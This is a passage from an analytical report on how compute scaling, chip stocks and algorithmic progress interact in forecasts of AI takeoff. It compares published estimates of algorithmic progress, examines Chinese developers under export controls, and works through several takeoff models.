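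Josephson had also answered Davidson's suggestion that AI researchers could extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He suspected that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of that size may be enough to find compute-dependent methods without full-size runs, but few people outside the laboratories can afford that many H100s.

### Thirty-six innovations

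Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used a broader sample of 36 innovations that went into training two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total compute behind every model trained for it. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

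The work in the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently or need no large training run to test. Among the other 27, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been if no project could have used more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if no project could have had more than eight H100s. He concludes that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even this estimate may overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers under one would try to use less compute.

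The newer innovations on Barnett's list more often needed large scale. Of the 15 from before 2023 that took a substantial number of operations, only three needed more than 10²². Of the 12 since then, nine did, and several newer architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts, took over 10²³. If the trend continues, he expects the median to reach 10²⁴ by 2028.

That could mean that researchers are running out of ideas that need little compute, or that they use more compute because they have it. His data can't distinguish between these explanations because they show only how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. But the compute used to train notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the compute used in the experiments on his list. This is some evidence for Davidson's view that researchers can manage with relatively smaller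 experiments.

The estimates leave out failed attempts, earlier work that each paper built on, later tests at larger scale, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. Discovery therefore probably took more resources than the list suggests, perhaps far more.

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Combining Barnett's estimates with Gundlach and colleagues' gains gives a rough idea of how much of the gain a compute cap would have prevented. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the transformer, which supplied 72 percent of the explained gain, but not the Chinchilla study, which took about 10²³ operations and supplied another 16 percent.

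Chinchilla is also the best example of small experiments misleading researchers. Kaplan's rule came from smaller models, and developers who trusted it at larger sizes wasted compute. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small scale and partly to avoidable choices, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful small experiments might have caught part of the error, but correcting it would have helped little with small models, where the two rules perform almost equally well.

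### Stored gains

Suppose researchers have already found a scale-dependent method, but a pause keeps training runs at 10²² operations while the world accumulates enough chips for runs of 10²⁶. When the pause ends, developers can use 10,000 times as much compute. If the method's advantage over older methods grows with scale as the transformer's advantage over LSTMs does, it increases 36-fold over that range. Effective compute, measured against the older methods, would then rise by a factor of 360,000.

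Holding compute back therefore also delays software gains, which then arrive together with the hardware. This favors early scaling, because if training runs grew steadily, the same gains would come gradually and people would have time to adjust to each step.

The release after a pause might not be sudden, though. According to Patel and Han, much of the research on models has gone into making larger runs possible, because training becomes unstable and memory runs out as models grow. Developers who had stayed at 10²² operations for years would have to solve these problems before they could use 10²⁶. Some of that work needs many chips at once, even if only briefly. One technique on Barnett's list for spreading a training run across machines took a negligible number of operations but used hardware with the capacity of nearly 500 H100s.

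If nobody has found the method yet, early scaling has two opposing effects. Forethought points out that a method that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later, when training runs are larger. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave about a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels and would have given about a 1,300-fold gain at 2023 levels. If human researchers had missed the transformer, AI systems that later discovered it with a large stock of chips available would have caused an enormous jump.

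But larger runs also make such methods harder to miss. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the transformer. In that world, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM a hundredfold, so somebody would surely notice. Early scaling can also reveal methods that look useless or harmful in small runs. If people find these methods before the takeoff threshold, they use up part of the software overhang.

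Which effect is larger probably depends on when compute rises. If it rises ten years before takeoff, human researchers have ten years to explore what works at the new scale. If it rises tenfold in the last year, they will have found only some of the new methods when AI takes over the research. The rest will still be undiscovered, and there will already be enough compute to make them valuable.

The earlier formula for the total room for improvement, *KL*/*T*, treated the software limit *L* as fixed. But if the best methods gain value with compute, *L* rises with the chip stock *K*. At the transformer's rate, a stock ten times larger raises *L* by a factor of 2.4, so the total room grows 24-fold instead of tenfold. That makes spare chips more dangerous, whether they accumulated during a pause or because early scaling paid for them. A company that only takes over a larger share of existing chips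 does not change *K* or *L*.

Not all software gains need large scale. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training text look like something automated researchers could find by changing the text, training a model, and checking whether it does better. If results from small models predict those from large models well enough, automated researchers could test many such changes on existing chips. Early scaling would do little to use up this part of the software overhang beforehand, except by funding more of the same trials.

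Forethought thinks scale dependence could make a software intelligence explosion less or more likely. If most past progress needed growing compute, then progress on a fixed stock of chips should be slower than we would predict from past progress. But a stock large enough for runs of 10³² operations might allow many methods that are out of reach at 10²⁷, and nobody knows how many there are or how much they would add.

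The *AI 2040* plan would increase training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² operations by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that anyone could hold algorithms back while training runs grew this much, because each increase in scale would make new methods easier to find. A cap on the size of training runs would work better than people have assumed. It would also prevent most of the gains from methods that depend on scale, so there would be less need to restrict research. But if chip production continued under the cap, those gains would arrive when the cap ended, along with the others that had built up.

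## Does algorithmic progress rise and fall with compute?

If governments or companies held compute back, researchers might keep improving software at the old pace. Any chips made in the meantime could then run much better algorithms. But if algorithms improve only as fast as research compute grows, a general slowdown in compute would slow software too. The past decade fits both possibilities, because compute, staff and money all grew quickly while algorithms improved quickly. Chinese developers, who have had to work with fewer chips, provide a rough test.

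### How fast do algorithms improve?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things. The best-known one comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The paper fits a formula in which a model's error at predicting text falls with larger size, more training data and a later calendar date, and it attributes the effect of the date to algorithms.

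*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to software. The estimated gain from software depends heavily on which family is used. It is fourfold a year with the Llama 2 models and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 models.

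*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar calculation with METR's time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very powerful AI. Its researcher tracked the least compute anyone had used to train a model to each of a dozen capability levels. The median yearly gain was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

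There are two newer estimates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and separated the progress all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. The shared gain was 7.5-fold over roughly 1.6 years, or about 3.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead estimates progress from the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on hard science questions with openly released models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

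| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy at predicting text | 3 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score on 38 combined benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Score on a benchmark index | 16 or 60 | 2–200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Score on one broad benchmark | 3.5 | – |
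| *Efficiency vs Capability*, 2026 | Score on science questions | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 |

MIRI's figures are higher mainly because they measure catch-up, which is how quickly developers become able to reproduce existing results with fewer resources. These developers know that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a large one. A software overhang concerns progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy.

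The weighted average also depends on one level, where the compute needed seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the average would be about 25-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic added that developers tune newer models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more on each answer. The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

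Most central estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier lie between threefold and tenfold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twofold to sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods become more valuable with scale, so part of any measured gain comes from larger training runs.

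This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the estimates rest on models that companies chose to train. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a developer decides how much compute and data to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. A company with excellent algorithms may outperform its competitors with a modest training run. Because small runs then perform well, the formula underestimates the effect of scale and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

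The 2024 study shows a sign of this. In experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.37, but the study's formula put the exponent at about 0.04. If selection explains the whole gap, the study overstates the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, and a threefold gain a year would shrink to about 13 percent a year.

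Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the error could also be in the other direction. In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent, the method gave 93 percent when better algorithms coincided with smaller datasets and 16.5 percent when they coincided with larger ones.

### Everything grew at once

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), most of that growth came from investment in hardware, which rose about 2.5-fold a year.

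Suppose that software improves exactly threefold a year while research compute and staff also triple, close to what Cunningham and colleagues assume. Software progress could be driven by compute alone, by staff alone, by both equally, or simply by the passage of time. All four theories would fit every past year perfectly, and their predictions would differ only if the growth of one of the inputs changed. If compute growth fell to 1.7-fold a year while staff kept tripling, software growth would eventually fall to 1.7-fold if compute alone drives it, to about 2.3-fold if compute and staff contribute equally, and not at all if it depends only on staff or only on time.

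Epoch AI argues that better algorithms also raise spending on chips, because each training run then yields a better product and people find more uses for cheaper AI. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress. So even a perfect correlation between compute and algorithmic progress wouldn't show how much software progress the world would lose if it had fewer chips.

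A sudden change in only one trend would be more informative, and there may have been one in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI notes that capabilities then kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data is the reason. This is good evidence that software can advance without ever-larger training runs. It is weaker evidence about the role of research compute, which continued to grow.

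Mertens and colleagues find a larger role for compute. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to the size of their training runs, and infer that developers without enough chips will probably fall behind at the frontier. But they also report that the compute of the best model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold, compared with about tenfold at the usual growth rate. Their first "best" model was Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. Starting from a small model makes the contribution of compute look larger than it was at the real frontier.

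### Developers with fewer chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, developers with fewer chips should have fallen further behind.

Algorithmic progress hasn't clearly risen and fallen with compute. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, which performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came close to matching OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps of 4 to 14 months.

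*From AGI to ASI* assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate seven months amounts to about a fourfold gap. The gap in raw training compute was much larger. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, while the largest models of early 2026 probably used more than a hundred times as many.

One explanation is that companies that can't buy more chips try harder to get more out of the ones they have. DeepSeek's record partly fits this explanation. It developed a form of attention that uses less memory and a version of mixture-of-experts that spreads work evenly across the parts of the network. V3.2-Exp was far more capable than V3 but needed about as much training compute.

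The comparison with Llama overstates DeepSeek's progress, though. Meta released Llama 3.1 only five months before V3, and a tenfold efficiency gain in five months would be 250-fold a year. It is much more likely that Meta used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Epoch AI regards V3 as another example of the usual trend.

DeepSeek doesn't stand out when researchers compare companies, though we would expect it to if a shortage of chips strongly encouraged efficiency. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, while Microsoft, which had no comparable shortage, used it 60 times as efficiently as they did. The Microsoft result shows that companies with plenty of chips also find ways to save compute. It isn't evidence that Microsoft had better algorithms for large models, because it is probably due in large part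 to the company's Phi models, which are small and were trained on synthetic text.

The other explanation is that DeepSeek used methods that researchers with larger budgets had found. Others had developed the transformer and mixture-of-experts, and OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile. Epoch AI finds R1's quick success less mysterious if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek trained its models on other models' output. Most of the difference between V3 and V3.2-Exp probably came from this kind of later training, which the compute estimates largely leave out.

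DeepSeek's statements support this second explanation. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from training methods and another factor of two from data. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

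Both explanations are probably partly true, but borrowing seems to explain more of the small lag. Export controls are therefore limited evidence about what a worldwide slowdown in compute growth would do. They restrict followers, who can still learn from leaders whose compute keeps growing. If everyone's compute grew slowly, there would be no such leaders to learn from, and algorithmic progress would probably slow more than China's record suggests.

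If a shortage of chips does lead to more efficient methods, developers with many more chips can use those methods too. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations to work in training runs much larger than DeepSeek's own.

### A forecast in which compute does everything

Whitfill and colleagues assume that research compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In the earlier notation, where *A* is software efficiency and *K* is research compute, their equation is

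d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^φ · *K*^λ.

This assumption is the research equation without labour, with 1 − β in place of φ. The paper describes it as plausible if researchers mostly wait for chips, and gives simplicity as the main reason for choosing it. It rules out a software intelligence explosion because, in the model, adding AI researchers can't speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

Their argument has three steps:

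1. Time horizon depends on effective compute. One percent more effective compute gives a horizon about 0.45 percent longer.
2. As in the research equation, the growth rate of software settles at a fixed multiple of that of research compute.
3. If training and research compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

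A comparison of models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families tested the first step. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, but it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The second step, that compute drives algorithmic progress, remains an assumption, because all the models within a family use the same algorithms and so comparing them can't test it.

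The argument also holds only if the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates. METR found that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. If it did, and compute growth didn't also speed up, something else contributed to the faster growth in the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen models is real, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years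 late instead of two.

### What happens when compute growth halves?

Suppose training and research compute both grow fourfold a year, and software efficiency does too. Effective compute then grows 16-fold a year. If compute growth slows to twofold and software growth eventually slows to match, effective compute will grow only fourfold a year.

Software progress slows gradually. With λ at 1 and φ at 0, as in the earlier examples, software improves threefold in the first year of the slowdown, 2.3-fold in the second and 2.1-fold in the third. This is because researchers start the slowdown with a lot of compute relative to their algorithms, and further progress becomes harder only over time.

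Continued growth in staff would partly offset a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. They seem to have given labour a weight of 0.67, the weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, but swapping the weights changes the result by only a few points. Their assumption that staff grows 1.6-fold a year matters more. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold growth, and with threefold growth and the same weights, the cut is about 36 percent. But staff growth might slow too, because the investors who pay for chips also pay for researchers.

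The table applies the same slowdown to a takeoff threshold of a thousand times today's effective compute. Staff numbers triple every year in every case. The first number in each cell is for compute that keeps growing fourfold a year, and the second is for compute whose growth slows to twofold a year starting today.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Years to the threshold | Software efficiency at the threshold (today = 1) | Change in software left (orders of magnitude) |
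| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute alone | 2.5 → 4.5 | 32 → 44 | −0.1 |
| Compute and labour equally | 2.6 → 4.1 | 26 → 56 | −0.3 |
| Labour alone | 2.8 → 3.9 | 21 → 69 | −0.5 |

In every row, holding back compute lets software get further ahead of it, as some people fear. If research compute alone drives progress, software gets only slightly further ahead and takeoff comes two years later. If labour alone drives progress, software gets much further ahead and takeoff comes about one year later. In both cases, human researchers make more of the software improvements before the threshold, which leaves fewer for AI to make.

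Whether a hardware overhang builds up depends on whether chip production slows too, or only the growth of training runs. If chip production slows so that the total stock also only doubles each year, the largest training runs use the same share of it as before and the overhang doesn't grow. If factories keep tripling the stock each year while developers hold back, the first row changes a lot. After 4.5 years the stock is 140 times as large and the largest training run only 23 times as large, so the hardware overhang has grown sixfold. Without the slowdown it would have halved. Slower software progress doesn't prevent this, and it delays the threshold, which gives the unused chips more time to accumulate.

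Under a cap that covers only training runs, research compute can keep growing fourfold each year while training runs double. If research compute alone drives progress, software efficiency also grows fourfold each year. The project then reaches the threshold after 3.3 years, with software 100 times as efficient as today's and a training run only ten times as large. If the chip stock has kept tripling each year, the hardware overhang is almost four times today's. The assumption that research compute alone drives progress makes a general slowdown in compute look safest, but it also makes a cap on training runs alone the surest way to let software outpace training compute.

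## How do takeoff models connect hardware and software?

The calculations so far have each changed one or two things and held the rest fixed, but early scaling changes several things at once. Extra chips bring the takeoff threshold closer, better AI attracts more money for chips, and both affect how fast software improves. A takeoff model puts these links into one set of equations, so anyone can change the spending and recalculate everything else.

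The main models differ on four points: whether research compute is an input to software progress, how easily AI labour can make up for other inputs, whether spending responds to AI progress, and whether software has an upper limit. Riché ran one of these models with faster spending growth. For the others, we have to infer the effect of early scaling from how they work.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

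In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson built on "Bio Anchors", an earlier forecast of when developers could train AGI. That forecast assumed that hardware and algorithms would each improve at a steady exponential rate. Davidson instead let both rates depend on how much companies spend on research and how much of the research AI can do.

He also measured takeoff differently from this report. He measured the time from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022 (20%-AI), to AI that could do all of them (100%-AI). His best guess was that 100%-AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20%-AI. Because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, the takeoff threshold probably falls between the two. He thought going from 100%-AI to superintelligence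 would probably take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

The model repeats four steps:

1. A developer trains an AI with more effective compute, and the AI can do a larger share of tasks. For shares between 20 and 100 percent, Davidson interpolated the compute required.
2. Investors respond to the AI's value. Davidson estimated that 20%-AI could readily add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so spending had a lot of room to grow.
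3. AI does part of the research. If it automates 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research and development, Davidson guessed that progress becomes about 1.3 times faster. At 40 percent, his guess was 1.8 times. (If AI did a fifth of the work for nothing and the staff moved to the other four-fifths, the speed-up would be 1/0.8, or 1.25.)
4. The extra money and AI labour make chips cheaper and algorithms better. Both raise the effective compute of the next training run, and the cycle starts again.

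In Davidson's simulations, automation shortened the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI by a factor of about 2.5. Software progress depends on research spending and gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, mention a shortage of compute for experiments only as a reason progress might slow after full automation.

The slides also break down the growth in effective compute by source. Over the previous decade, higher spending on the largest training runs had added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper compute 0.1, and better algorithms 0.4. During the crossing, Davidson expected spending to add 0.3, cheaper compute 0.2, and better algorithms 0.8. Algorithms would improve twice as fast because AI would do some of the research, while spending would grow more slowly as developers reached the limits of their budgets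 or of the world's supply of AI chips.

On a rough calculation from these figures, early scaling brings 20%-AI forward, and the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI depends on whether spending can still grow.

| Spending during the crossing | Growth in effective compute (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to cross a 10,000-fold gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows more slowly, as Davidson expected | 1.3 | 3.1 |
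| Stops growing, because early scaling has used up the room | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Grows as fast as in the previous decade | 1.5 | 2.7 |

In the second row, early scaling makes takeoff almost a year longer, as its proponents hope. This fits Davidson's explanation of the fastest takeoffs. He thought developers could cross the gap in under a year largely because they could quickly start using a larger fraction of the world's chips. They can't do this if they are already using that fraction when 20%-AI arrives.

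But the calculation leaves out the cruder software. To cancel the extra year, algorithms would have to improve by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.8. If φ is 0 in the research equation, software only 1.4 times cruder would improve that fast at first, although the speedup would fade as researchers caught up.

Davidson's estimates also complicate Altman's pairing of short timelines with slow takeoff, because they link shorter timelines to faster takeoff. His median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, and he gave takeoff a 50 percent chance of lasting less than three years. With a median of 10³¹, AGI would come sooner and the chance of a takeoff that short would rise to 70 percent. His explanation is that when AI is hard to build, developers have already increased their share of the chips before it arrives, and hardware may be close to its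 physical limits. This correlation comes from how hard AGI is to build, so it isn't evidence against early scaling, which shortens timelines in another way.

### Riché's runs of the model

Riché used the public web version of Davidson's model to check his own simpler model. He raised two settings together, keeping them equal: the growth rate of the share of world output spent on compute, and the growth rate of that share after a "wake-up", when investors grasp what AI is worth. He tried this with Davidson's best-guess settings and again with a lower training requirement. Takeoff's peak speed rose, as his own model had predicted.

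This is the closest thing to a direct test of early scaling, but it also raises the wake-up setting, which controls spending once AI is already valuable. Raising that setting resembles the third row of the table above and would speed up takeoff even if earlier spending had no effect. A cleaner test would raise only the first setting and let spending reach the same final level in both runs.

Davidson mainly measures how long the whole takeoff lasts, but Riché also looked at its peak speed. A takeoff could last longer and still have a faster final stage. The length matters to people who want more time to experiment on powerful systems, and the peak speed matters to those who fear losing control in a particular week.

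The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Both assume that chips and algorithms trade off at a fixed level of effective compute, and Riché took some of his numbers from Davidson's report. He wrote that the runs were "clearly not enough" to show that his model was correct. They do show that his result holds when research responds to money and automation, which his own model left out.

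### Investors who see AI coming

Davidson's investors react once AI becomes valuable, whereas *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, has a single planner with perfect foresight who knows in advance how valuable AI will be. The planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize the value of consumption over time. Chips and research raise effective compute, which the planner can use to train larger models or run more copies. AI then automates more tasks, and the larger economy pays for more investment.

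The baseline of *GATE* includes a form of early scaling, because its planner knows what is coming and has reason to buy chips before AI can do much. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation needs and lets them learn from the results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment. The difference between the two cases is therefore a rough proxy for early scaling, and AI should arrive sooner in the baseline.

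Early scaling's effect on takeoff speed depends mostly on adjustment costs, the extra expense of adding chips and other capital quickly. If these costs are low, investors who waited can catch up suddenly once AI proves valuable, causing the kind of jump that early scaling is supposed to prevent. If they are high, nobody can add many chips during takeoff, so waiting is less dangerous. Early scaling then mainly means that more chips are in place when AI starts improving its own software.

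*GATE* can't represent every version of the objection. In the model, software research is a separate investment from the chips that train and run AI, so there is no obvious way to include the shortage of experiments that worries Whitfill and Wu. Users can limit how efficient hardware becomes, but the model represents algorithmic progress as a single number. Epoch AI acknowledges that this misses how improvements vary with the scale of training.

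### AI labour that is made of chips

In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule in which society always spends the same fraction of its output on chips, so this spending grows only as fast as the economy. They call the result the software-hardware model.

AI labour in this model is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips and the quality of each chip. It can replace people in four kinds of work: ordinary production, general research, software research and chip research. With rounded estimates, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it accelerates until output is infinite at a finite date, if

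0.5·*f*ₐ + *f*ᵧ + *f*ₛ + 5·*f*ₕ > 1.

The letters stand for the share of tasks that AI does in general research (*f*ₐ), production (*f*ᵧ), software research (*f*ₛ) and chip research (*f*ₕ). Chip research has the largest weight because it has historically run into diminishing returns much more slowly than research in general.

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1, which is the boundary. With 5 percent automation in the other three, it rises to about 1.3. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates this combination, and growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years.

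The fraction of output spent on chips doesn't appear in the condition. On this model, early scaling can't turn a takeoff that would have fizzled out into an explosive one, or the reverse, but it can change the pace. In the earlier notation, once AI does all software research, research labour is software efficiency times the chips that run the AI researchers, or *L* = *A* · *K*. The research equation then becomes

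growth rate = θ · *K*^λ · *A*^(λ+φ−1).

With λ at 1 and φ at 0, which fits the rounded estimate for software, the exponent on *A* is zero. Suppose early scaling has given a project ten times the chips and left its software a tenth as efficient. Its software then improves ten times as fast as it otherwise would. The lower efficiency has no net effect on that rate, because cruder software leaves easier discoveries to make but runs fewer AI researchers per chip.

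The rounded estimate lies between 0.825, from the chess program Stockfish, and about 1.3, from other software. At 1.3, crude software is a handicap, and the project's software improves about six times as fast instead of ten times. This agrees with Riché's model, in which the number of copies also mattered much more than the crudeness of the software.

The model can't show how much sooner takeoff would come, because the user supplies the automated shares and extra chips don't bring automation any closer in the model. Davidson and colleagues also list compute and data bottlenecks among the things they left out in 2025. They used an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of another input. The 2026 paper reports that bottlenecks don't overturn its result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

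### Separating the uses of compute

In the software-hardware model, chips help software research only by running AI researchers. The model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also includes the compute that experiments need. Its inputs to software research are research compute, coding labour, and research judgement (the ability to choose experiments worth running).

Early scaling supplies compute, but not coding labour or research judgement. It should still speed up AI progress, because researchers can run more experiments. But if good judgement is scarce, they will spend some of the extra compute on experiments that teach them little. Once AI can supply coding labour and judgement in large amounts, the same chips become more useful, so early scaling would make takeoff faster than earlier progress would lead us to expect.

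Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for training, for experiments, and for running the AI researchers (inference). Training compute helps determine an AI's capabilities, which combine with human labour and the other two kinds of compute to improve the algorithms.

They measure the strength of this loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates on its own if a gain in capability raises research effort enough to produce a larger gain in the next round. Under the best available estimates, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported came while the company's models gained 16 points, which, even if the report is accurate, is only 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure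 has been rising.

This test doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so early scaling doesn't strengthen the loop as long as the elasticities stay constant. But they may change. If AI labour and experiments are complements, smarter AI adds less and less to research once experiments run short. A project with more compute for experiments gets further before this happens, so early scaling could keep the loop going for longer.

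Extra inference compute currently seems to add little to AI research. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost with that of human work on the same problem. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each one percent improvement, and its returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but if they are typical, a company with ten times as many chips for running AI researchers would currently get much less than ten times the research progress. This could change quickly with more capable AI.

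In a fuller version of the model, more capable AI also raises economic output or a company's budget, and the money buys more compute. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main estimate, partly because they expect larger economic effects to be slower. They note that AI developers get most of their money from investors betting on future progress. An impressive model could therefore attract more funding well before it earns revenue. In that case, early scaling could speed up spending during takeoff, as in the third row of the earlier table, instead of using up the room for more spending, as in the second.

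An appendix looks at scale-dependent algorithms, using a deliberately extreme equation:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *T* is now training compute. Better algorithms help only while *A* is below *T*. If *A* is 50 and *T* is 100, capability is 5,000, and better algorithms can at most double it. If early scaling has raised *T* to 1,000, capability is 50,000, and better algorithms can raise it twentyfold. In this model, compute sets the upper limit on software, and more compute leaves much more for AI researchers to find.

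The true limit is probably less strict. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, because training runs kept growing, developers may have found methods that work best in large ones. With a fixed stock of chips, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. More software progress would then be possible without early scaling, and the extra chips would make less difference to the total.

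### More AI labour or more capable AI labour?

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the assumption, made in most earlier models including the AI Futures Project's, that enough weak researchers can do the work of any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The criticism matters for early scaling because extra chips can supply more copies of an AI without making it any better.

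Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on them. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 taken from *GATE*. This elasticity is between research tasks, while Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is between researchers and chips. For AI progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

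Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns against reading this figure as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

Compute in this model means only inference compute, and neither condition depends on how much there is. The amount does affect how much research gets done, and the model's equation for research output shows when it does. In the table, human researchers alone produce 1 unit of research, and AI labour is measured in the same units.

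| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research with 10 units of AI labour | With 100 units | With unlimited AI labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 366 |

Ten times as many chips make research only 1.3 times faster when AI can do half the tasks, because people are still needed for the other half, but about six times faster when AI can do 90 percent. If early scaling has left the AI less efficient, part of this gain disappears because each chip supplies less labour.

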